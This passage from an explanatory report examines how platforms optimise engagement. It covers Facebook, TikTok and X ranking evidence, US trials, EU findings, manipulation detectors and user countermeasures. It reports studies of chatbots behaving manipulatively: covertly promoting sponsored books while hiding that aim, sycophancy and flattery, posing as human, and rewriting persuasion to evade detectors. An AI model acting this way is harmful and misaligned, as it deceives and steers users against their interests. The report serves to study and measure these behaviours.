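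Notifications reach people after they have closed an app. Yancey and Settles (2020), of the language-learning company Duolingo, described software that learned which wording of a daily reminder worked best for each learner. It raised the number of daily users by 0.5%. Many of those learners probably wanted the reminder, so optimising a notification to bring people back is not suspicious in itself. An investigator could compare the time of each notification with the time of the event it reports. If a company holds back news of a friend's comment until the user seems about to stop using the app, it is timing the message for its own benefit.

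Variable rewards are good things that arrive unpredictably, such as a funny video after several dull ones. In the game with two squares, an occasional reward was enough to keep players on the target. Lindström and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million social media posts and found that people posted again sooner when they had been getting more likes. This shows that people respond to the amount of reward, but not that unpredictability itself keeps them posting. Rewards also arrive unpredictably in a newest-first feed or a letterbox, so unpredictability alone is weak evidence of manipulation. Stronger evidence would be a log showing that an app had received likes and delayed displaying them.

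Some controls have little effect even when people can find them. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reported for NPR on internal TikTok documents in a poorly redacted Kentucky court filing. After TikTok introduced a prompt about time limits, teenagers' average use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The limits in the phone experiment, which people could not easily override, cut use by 16%. A prompt that users can dismiss respects those who want to carry on, and the small effect might mean that most were content. But a TikTok project manager had written that the goal was not to reduce time spent, and the company judged the tool partly by whether its media coverage improved public trust. TikTok replied that the complaint quoted selectively and took outdated documents out of context.

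### Facebook's points for a comment

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) later examined the change for *The Wall Street Journal*, using documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. They found that Facebook had also been worried because users were commenting and posting less.

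The new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how close the people were. Four substantial comments from people arguing could therefore outweigh 100 likes.

Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had become more negative to reach people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from half of its output to 80%. Clementson says user-level experiments miss this effect on the supply of posts. The 80% figure is only the party's own estimate, though, and parties have other reasons to attack their rivals.

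Facebook staff proposed removing the extra weight given to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company did this for health and civic content. According to an internal account from April 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, the metric the company was trying to raise.

Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced the history of Facebook's angry-face reaction for *The Washington Post*. From 2017, Facebook gave it as much weight as five likes, as it did the other emoji reactions. An employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September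 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not fall.

If activity did not fall, Facebook had not needed the angry-face points to keep people active. That makes a deliberate plan to profit from anger less likely and fits Klenk's idea of careless influence better. The decision on reshares looks worse for the company because it knew of a harm, had a remedy and weighed that remedy against its own score.

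### What the US trials made public

US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so many plaintiffs have sued over design instead. In Los Angeles, a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. A jury found both companies liable in spring 2026, and in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*; MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, disputing the jury's conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Google appealed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over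 users' social media addiction*, 2026).

The verdict establishes legal responsibility, subject to the appeals. It is weaker evidence about the effect of any one feature, because nobody can observe how this woman would have fared without the apps, or with the same apps but without autoplay.

A larger case opened in Oakland, California, in August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try their consumer protection claims against Meta, with an advisory jury hearing the evidence and the judge deciding the case (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). The states cited Meta documents, including one that described young users as "the best ones" and another that called teenagers "hooked", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). About a week later, Meta agreed to pay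 $17 billion and add child-safety measures. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) counts 47 states in the deal, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* refers to 29. The settlement ended the trial before the judge ruled on what the documents proved.

The most quotable internal documents often provide little evidence about how a product was designed. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) takes its title from a chat in which Meta employees compared Instagram to a drug. The remark suggests that some staff were uneasy, but it may have been a joke, and it doesn't describe any design decision.

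Meta's own research is more useful. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters on court filings about Project Mercury, a study that Meta ran in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project, and its staff argued internally that media coverage of social media had influenced the answers. The company later said that the method was flawed. That objection is reasonable, because participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better. But at least one researcher at Meta defended the results, and Meta could have run a better study. Even a study without these flaws would have measured the effect of leaving Facebook altogether, not the effect of its ranking.

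More documents became public in autumn 2026. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta set an internal goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who has linked social media to worsening mental health. Meta also rebuffed staff who wanted to study its effects on teenagers, according to the same documents. The documents are better evidence of how the company handled criticism than of how it ranked posts. But a company that turns down such research will have fewer findings to disclose in later cases, so the lack of an incriminating study is weak evidence that its product is safe.

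The public record is also partial, because plaintiffs choose the most damaging passages and companies try to keep others secret. Before the Oakland trial, the judge called the number of Meta's requests to seal evidence "shocking", according to Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears*. Further trials may make more evidence public. CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reports that an August ruling let thousands of addiction cases proceed, and that a New Mexico judge had found Meta to be a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. Other cases end early, as when Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial in October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

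### What X's code reveals

Most platforms disclose only fragments of their ranking software. X published large parts of its code in March 2023, when it was still Twitter, and again in January 2026. The 2023 documentation also gave the weights used in the ranking formula at the time.

| Predicted action | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
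| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 150 |
| Asking to see less, muting or blocking | −74 | −148 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −738 |

Twitter's engineers explained that they had originally set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score. Replies are much rarer than likes, so they needed a larger weight. The 27-to-1 ratio therefore does not necessarily mean that Twitter valued a reply 27 times as much as a like. If likes are 27 times as common as replies, doubling a post's chance of a reply raises its score by as much as doubling its chance of a like. The weights still favour posts that provoke an unusual number of replies, for good or bad reasons.

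The engineers also wrote that they had since adjusted the weights periodically to improve the platform's metrics. The formula covers only a user's likely reactions to one post, but if those metrics were measured over weeks or months, the adjustments may have favoured long-term effects too.

The 2026 release contains the formula and the list of predicted actions but not the values of the weights. According to its documentation, X has removed its hand-designed signals and now relies on a large neural network that learns from each user's history of likes, replies and other actions. The release does not include the trained network that serves real users or the data it learned from. An outsider therefore cannot use the release to calculate which of two posts X would rank higher for a given person.

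Twitter's published code is good evidence about its hand-written rules. In 2023, readers found labels in the code that marked whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to measure the effects of changes, and removed them. If the published code had no such labels, that would be some evidence against a hand-written political boost, provided that X runs the code it publishes.

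Published code can't show whether the ranking favours one political side. Gauthier and colleagues and Morosini and colleagues both found relatively more right-leaning posts in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one. A network can learn to produce that pattern from users' reactions even if no line of code mentions politics. To test for political favouritism directly, an auditor would need to run the trained network on pairs of posts that differed only in their political side, using the histories of many kinds of user.

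### The European Commission's findings

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, can demand internal data that researchers cannot get. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings about engagement-driven design. The Act requires these platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so a company can break the rules by failing to examine a risk, even if nobody has measured how much harm a particular feature causes.

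The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) announced the first set on 6 February, covering infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss, which fits the 1.4% reduction in the Kentucky documents. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Stokel-Walker for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

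On 10 July, the Commission reached similar conclusions about Instagram and Facebook. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), adds that Meta disregarded available information about minors' use at night, and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could encourage compulsive use. Meta's time-management tools for teenagers were on by default but, again, easy to dismiss. In both cases the Commission relied on the company's risk reports, internal data and documents, its answers to questions, published research and interviews with experts. The announcements give no figures for how much any feature changed people's behaviour, so outsiders cannot yet judge how strong that part of the case is. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) considers the legal basis of the Meta decision contestable.

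The findings of 6 November concern ranking more directly. They address the rabbit hole effect, in which TikTok's "For You" feed shows more and more of what a user has already watched, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because they were concerned about repetition. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

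The Commission concluded that TikTok does too little to vary the feed, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a request to see less of something. This seems to conflict with the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, in which the button cut the share of cooking videos almost to the level of a new account. But their test accounts pressed it consistently over 200 videos, whereas a real person may press it once on a sad video and then pause over the next one. If pauses count for more, sad videos will return. Outside researchers cannot check this explanation because the Commission has kept its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming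 them.

TikTok acknowledged the problem in its 2025 risk report, calling it "Concentrated Content". In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the legal researcher Isola (2026) points out that TikTok gave one set of ratings to a broad category of engagement risks, which makes it impossible to separate the recommender's contribution. TikTok rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium, based partly on the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola notes that the safeguard against concentrated content is meant to space out videos that don't break the rules, so counting removals cannot show whether it works.

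TikTok may have better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had kept a control group of about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Chase Nasca, who was in this group, was 16 when he took his own life in February 2022. He had been watching a series of videos about sadness and suicide. We cannot tell from his death whether the safeguard would have helped him. Companies need a control group to learn whether a change works, although that does not justify withholding a safeguard indefinitely. If TikTok assigned the group at random, comparing it with other users would show how much the safeguard reduced repeated exposure, which its risk report should have measured.

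TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". None of the three sets of findings is a final decision. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and only a later decision could impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A decision in the latest case could come in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The Commission is still separately investigating rabbit hole effects on Facebook and Instagram.

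### What documents prove about intent

An experiment can show that a feed changed people, but not whether anyone at the company knew, because an accident and a plan can produce the same result. Internal documents can show what the company knew. Facebook's reshare decision comes close to meeting Ashton's test for intent, because staff had measured the harm and proposed an alternative, and the company held back because the change would probably lower its own metric. Even so, the decision shows only that Facebook accepted a harmful side effect, not that it wanted one.

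A researcher's warning shows that the researcher foresaw a problem, but it becomes evidence about the company only when someone with the power to change the product received it and made a decision. A document with a date, a named recipient and a rejected alternative is therefore stronger evidence than a page of alarming chat messages.

The most valuable document would be an internal experiment report, along with a record of what managers did after reading it. These could show both that the product affected users and that the company knew. An investigator with limited time should ask for those reports before emails.

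## Detecting manipulation techniques in text

An investigator who cannot get a company's internal documents may still have the messages it sent. Software can search those messages for rhetorical techniques that propagandists often use, and it can process far more text than a team of people can.

### How a technique detector learns

To build a detector, human readers called annotators first mark each passage that uses a technique from a list of defined techniques. A model then learns from their examples to mark such passages in new texts.

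*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition whose data researchers still use. Six professional annotators marked passages in 536 news articles, using a list of 18 techniques. The organisers later merged some of the rare techniques and dropped another, which left 8,981 marked passages and 14 techniques. These included loaded language (words chosen for their emotional force), appeals to fear, and false dilemmas, which present two options as the only ones. Two annotators read each article separately, then settled their differences with a third person. Agreement between individual annotators and the final version averaged 0.6, where 1 is perfect.

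Competitors had to find the marked passages in one task and name the technique in a given passage in the other. The organisers scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). The best scores were 51.55 out of 100 for finding passages and 62.07 for naming techniques. The best system at naming techniques scored 77 on loaded language, the most common technique, but only 8 on a rare category that included bandwagon appeals ("everyone else is doing it").

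Later SemEval competitions covered memes and news in nine languages. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) tested large language models on the 2020 articles. Gemini Flash 2.5 did best, with an F1 of 63.62. This isn't directly comparable with the 2020 scores, because the models read a whole article and listed its techniques without having to locate them. Gemini found 78% of the techniques, but only 54% of its answers were right. When asked to explain its choices, GPT-4.1 found 95%, but only 37% of its answers were right.

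*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 5,300 news sentences and social media posts in English and Arabic, from a collection of about 48,000. The models had to classify each text as using at least one of 23 techniques or none. The scores below are the average F1 across these two classes, from 0 to 1.

| Detector | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.470 | 0.499 |
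| GPT-5, without training on the labels | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without training on the labels | 0.673 | 0.505 |
| Small model trained on the labels | 0.735 | 0.763 |

When the small model also had to mark the exact passage and name its technique, it scored 0.24 in English and 0.41 in Arabic. Annotators' agreement on passages was about 0.54 in both languages. Stronger models may score higher, but no model can reliably match labels that trained people disagree on.

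Detectors also adapt poorly to new material. Kmainasi and colleagues found that training a model only on English made it worse at Arabic. Even within English, on the yes-or-no task, training on a larger collection raised the score on new test data from 0.582 to 0.711 but lowered it on an older test set from 0.641 to 0.593. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), a simple classifier scored 0.68 on loaded language in Polish and 0.32 in Russian. There were fewer than half as many Russian examples, so language may not be the only cause of the difference.

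### Dialogues and chatbots

Manipulation in conversation is hard to label because a sentence such as "do whatever you like" can be a generous offer or a threat. For *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), three annotators read each of 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. They recorded whether one character manipulated the other, which of 11 techniques the character used, and which of five vulnerabilities, such as low self-esteem, the technique exploited. Their agreement on whether a dialogue contained manipulation was 0.596, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

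GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged 65.7% of the test dialogues on which all three annotators had agreed. A program that always answered "manipulative" would have done better, because about 69% of these dialogues were manipulative. The model tended to mistake swearing and insults for manipulation. A version of Llama 2 trained on the dialogues reached 76.8%.

Film characters also talk more dramatically than most people. Later datasets use speech that is less scripted. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) takes it from reality shows, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) takes it from web videos.

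Other tests look for manipulative design in chatbots. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models. Three of those models also judged all the replies, including their own.

| Category | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Sneaking (changing a text's meaning when asked to reword or summarise it) | 79% |
| User retention (trying to become the user's friend) | 77% |
| Harmful generation (such as writing misinformation on request) | 55% |
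| Anthropomorphism (posing as a person) | 35% |
| Brand bias (favouring the developer's products) | 29% |
| Sycophancy | 13% |

The average was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke such behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary conversations. A model that writes misinformation on request may be dangerous, but it isn't manipulating the person who asked. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and a score can become outdated even if a model keeps its name. GPT-4o's sycophancy score of 16% was measured well before the update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering people.

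*CogManip* (2026) extends this kind of testing to 1,000 longer conversations and 15 strategies. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif and Rosales Laguan, 2025) tested models as detectors and reported scores from 65.2% to 89.7%. The models were consistently weak at recognising patterns that undermine people's autonomy, which is central to many definitions of manipulation.

### When most messages are honest

As with the audit of users' choices described earlier, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose that 5% of messages are manipulative and a detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Out of 1,000 messages, it gives these results:

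| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 50 | 45 |
| Honest | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are correct. If half the messages were manipulative, as in many test sets, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

MentalManip used GPT-4 Turbo to search a large film corpus for manipulative dialogues. It then checked 1,378 flagged dialogues and judged only 464 (34%) to be manipulative.

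A similar problem affects *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), a tool that warns people about manipulative chatbot replies. Its detector matched the researchers' script 92% of the time when they were choosing a detector, but about 80% of the time in the experiment. It caught about 87% of the scripted manipulation and flagged about 25% of the other replies. Since 10 of the 28 replies in each session were meant to be manipulative, about two-thirds of its flags were correct. If only 5% of replies were manipulative, about one flag in six would be correct at the same error rates.

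Reducing false alarms helps more than catching every case. If the detector in the table flagged only 1% of honest messages, 83% of its alarms would be correct. Running a second detector on the flagged messages would achieve almost as much, provided the two made unrelated mistakes. If both mistook swearing for manipulation, the second would not remove those false alarms.

### Why a technique is not proof of optimisation

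When a detector correctly flags a message, that shows only that the message uses a technique. Da San Martino and colleagues' examples include Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" for repetition, and a headline in which the World Health Organization calls the coronavirus "Public Enemy Number 1" for name-calling. Honest writers also use emotion when the subject deserves it. To show that a message was optimised, an investigator would need evidence that somebody tried alternatives and kept whichever got the best response.

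An optimised message may also contain none of the listed techniques. The 2020 competition left out card stacking (presenting only the facts that favour one side) because annotators would have had to compare several sources to recognise it. The online shop described earlier uses card stacking when it selects genuine reviews.

Someone who knows about detectors can also write text that evades them. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026), language models rewrote persuasive texts in six languages to make the persuasion subtler and harder to detect. On English news, GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 score for detecting persuasion fell from 0.74 on the original texts to 0.40 on the rewritten ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The pattern was the same in the other languages. When the models made the persuasion stronger, it became easier to detect.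 Annotators checked a sample of the generated texts and nearly always found them persuasive, but the researchers did not test whether the subtle versions changed anyone's mind.

The detectors' scores also depended on the source of the text. On arguments from a Reddit debating forum, the four detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.67 even before any rewriting. Half of these arguments were persuasive, so labelling every one persuasive would have scored 0.67.

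### Signs visible only across many messages

Optimisation leaves some traces that no single message can reveal. One is drift towards whatever wins reactions. Even an unreliable detector can help to measure it, because its errors can be subtracted. For the 90% detector, if p is the true share of manipulative messages:

share flagged = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A classifier might detect 90% of the messages that use a manipulation technique and wrongly flag 10% of those that don't. If it flags 14% of a campaign's messages in January and 18% in June, the true share of messages using the technique has risen from 5% to 10%. This assumes that the error rates stayed the same, which is doubtful if the topic or style has changed.

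Detecting small changes in manipulation requires a lot of text. In the competition for likes that El and Zou simulated, the share of one model's posts that were misleading rose from 1.7% to 4.8% after training. An auditor whose detector is right 90% of the time would need about 2,750 posts from before training and as many from after to have an 80% chance of confirming the rise. News events can also change what a campaign writes, so the auditor should compare the campaign with similar senders and check whether its changes followed the reactions to its earlier posts.

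Another sign of manipulation is that different readers get different versions of a message. Tailoring is often innocent, as when a bus company sends each district its own timetable, but it is more suspicious when the versions conflict. For example, a candidate might promise tenants a rent freeze and assure landlords that there won't be one. Neither message has to contain a listed technique, and neither group would normally see the other's. Auditors could collect both with test accounts or data donations. They would have to compare messages by type of reader, because a random sample can easily miss a small targeted group, such as the 2% of users who got harmful advice from the therapy chatbot.

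People's choices can also reveal steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue with the help of a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so without steering, readers should have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Detection accuracy in the table is the share of the books people named as promoted that were sponsored, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

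| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hardly any individual reader could identify what the secretive chatbot was promoting, but an auditor with 50 of its conversations probably could. About 20 of the 50 readers would have chosen a sponsored book, and the probability of 20 or more doing so by chance is less than one in a thousand. The auditor would need to know which books were sponsored, or compare the readers' choices with those of people using a neutral assistant.

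Coordinated posting is a third sign. If dozens of accounts repeatedly share the same links within seconds of each other, one person may be running them all. But fans and campaign volunteers also post together. A language model can also word each post differently, so that a search for copied text misses them. It is hard to tell how accurate these methods are because outsiders seldom know which accounts were working together. Lists of accounts removed by platforms help, but they omit the networks the platforms missed.

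### How much people notice

When Salvi and colleagues' chatbot openly tried to persuade people, 22.3% of them reported bias, compared with 14.6% when it hid its aim. Those who noticed bias usually also identified a promoted book correctly, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias in the first place.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people detected manipulation even less often. Their 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, claimed to have human memories or favoured a worse hotel. Participants could flag any reply they thought manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten manipulative replies the researchers had scripted. Some may have noticed the manipulation without flagging it. When participants later rated how present such tactics had been, their average ratings were near the middle of the scale.

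### Whether labels and warnings help

The earlier experiments on assistants with hidden aims did not show how much of their effect depended on secrecy. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that secrecy may not account for much of it. The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also let people choose between their book and a dollar, then explained the promotion and let them choose again. Roughly a third kept the book at first. After the explanation, that share fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced active persuasion, so most of those who had kept the book stood by their choice. This is some evidence that they endorsed it, although the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average and little money was at stake.

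Labels that describe the source of a message have a similarly weak effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), nearly 95% of readers who saw an AI label believed it, but the messages changed their views about as much as unlabelled ones did. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less. It did not measurably reduce their belief that they had been right or make them more willing to repair the relationship, though the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

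More intrusive warnings may work better. In *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021), people judged misleading tweets about COVID-19 vaccines less accurate when a warning covered the tweet, but not when a small tag accompanied it. *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024) found that labels made people less inclined to comment on posts.

The AI Watchdog experiment tested warnings about particular replies. When the detector found manipulation, an animated dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to think again. Participants who could dismiss this warning followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% for those who had no warnings. Only 13% of them chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those without warnings. Yet they flagged hardly any more replies as manipulative. Participants who had to write a response before continuing followed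 63.0% of the suggestions, which showed no clear benefit from the requirement.

Each group had only 30 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The results also cover only the manipulative suggestions. With so many false alarms, the dog may have made people warier of good advice too.

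## Tests of what users can do

People who suspect that a feed is manipulating them can learn to spot the tricks, make the app harder to open, use the platform's own controls, or install a tool that changes the feed. Researchers have tested all four and found that most help a little, but the tests tend to be short, and many rely on volunteers who already wanted to change something.

### Learning to recognise techniques

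Training is meant to prepare people before they see manipulative content, whereas a warning label appears alongside it. An inoculation video warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, shows a harmless example of a manipulation technique and explains what is wrong with it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of five such videos on 5,416 Americans. Each video lasted about 90 seconds and covered one technique, such as scapegoating or false dilemmas. Participants watched either an inoculation video or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented posts, some of which used the technique.

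The training improved people's ability to recognise the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. It had less effect on which posts they said they would share (0.10 to 0.22), and that effect was clear for only three of the five videos. The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked some viewers, within 24 hours, to name the technique in a headline. Viewers did better than a matched group who had not seen the videos, but by at most 4.5 percentage points. This was slightly less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

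A later trial on Instagram looks more encouraging. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed young adults in the UK a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. Afterwards, 59.6% of those who answered a question about an invented headline recognised the manipulation, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%.

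However, the question had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. Instagram's advertising system also doesn't allow purely random assignment, and in the video group, only people who had watched at least half of the video could receive the question. The researchers approached 45,285 people in the video group to get 403 answers, and 188,137 in the control group to get as many. Viewers were therefore about four times as likely to respond, probably because they were more interested in the subject, which could explain part of the 21-point gap. At five months, the researchers could not tell whether the same people were answering.

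Other experiments suggest that the benefit fades. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of training: a written message about climate science, a game in which players spread invented misinformation, and a short video about emotional language. The table shows the benefit in standard deviations. Each kind of training had its own test, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

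| Training | Straight afterwards | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, possibly chance | No clear effect |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

A second video on day nine about how to spot emotional language raised the last figure to 0.44, while one that only repeated the warning left it at 0.26. What people remembered mattered more than how motivated they were. The immediate video result comes from 5,703 people and the 29-day result from 2,220, and people who return for a follow-up may be keener than those who don't. Maertens and colleagues also write that the effect of videos lost significance within two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.23, so it is safest to assume that people need reminders.

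Some critics object that this kind of training makes people distrust everything. Suppose someone flags 60 of 100 manipulative posts and 30 of 100 honest ones before training, and 80 and 50 afterwards. They catch more manipulation only because they have become more suspicious of all posts. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes how a re-analysis of eight studies started this dispute. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) responded by re-analysing 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that training improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without increasing their general tendency to doubt. This is good evidence against the objection, but two of the researchers had helped to develop the videos, so an independent team should repeat the analysis.

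Recognising every manipulative post would not protect people from a feed that influences them through its choice of posts. Training people to spot emotional language could also lead them to dismiss an honest writer who is angry for good reason.

### Delays, limits and leaving

Another approach is to use the feed less. An app called one sec makes people wait a few seconds when they try to open a distracting app, then asks whether they still want to. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. Users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open an app, and by the sixth week they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. The 37% figure compares people with their own earlier behaviour, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The users had also chosen to install the app, which suggests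 they wanted to cut down.

The evidence for time limits is stronger because Allcott, Gentzkow and Song assigned them at random. Their limits reduced use far more than TikTok's prompt, which teenagers could dismiss with a tap. Their participants differed from TikTok's teenagers in age and motivation, but the gap in effect is large enough to suggest that a limit should be hard to cancel on impulse.

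Some users leave a platform altogether. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day and improved well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations, but people knew less about the news. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group. The experiment covered only people who would accept less than about $100 to leave, so it provides little evidence about those most attached to the site.

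None of these measures changes how a feed ranks posts. Someone who halves their time on an app sees fewer posts, but the app still ranks them with the same formula.

### Pressing "Not interested"

Platforms offer buttons for rejecting recommendations, and Mozilla tested YouTube's on real users. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, gave volunteers a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. They randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, and the button sent YouTube a different message in each. For one group it sent nothing, which showed what YouTube would have recommended anyway. Mozilla reports how many unwanted recommendations each message prevented:

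| Message to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

One volunteer rejected a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough every week, and was still getting similar medical horror stories three months later. YouTube replied in a statement quoted by 9to5Google that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers.

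Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got a very different result with test accounts in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They played 40 videos on a topic on each account, then tried one way of getting rid of that topic. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage. No method had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

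The 88% and the 11% measure different things. Liu and colleagues counted how much of one topic remained on the homepage after an automated account had rejected it repeatedly and done nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever they disliked, then went on using YouTube normally, and may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected. The button seems to work when a machine does nothing but reject a topic, but much less well when a person uses it. Many people don't use it at all. In a survey of 300 US adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% did not know that it existed.

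### When a request conflicts with behaviour

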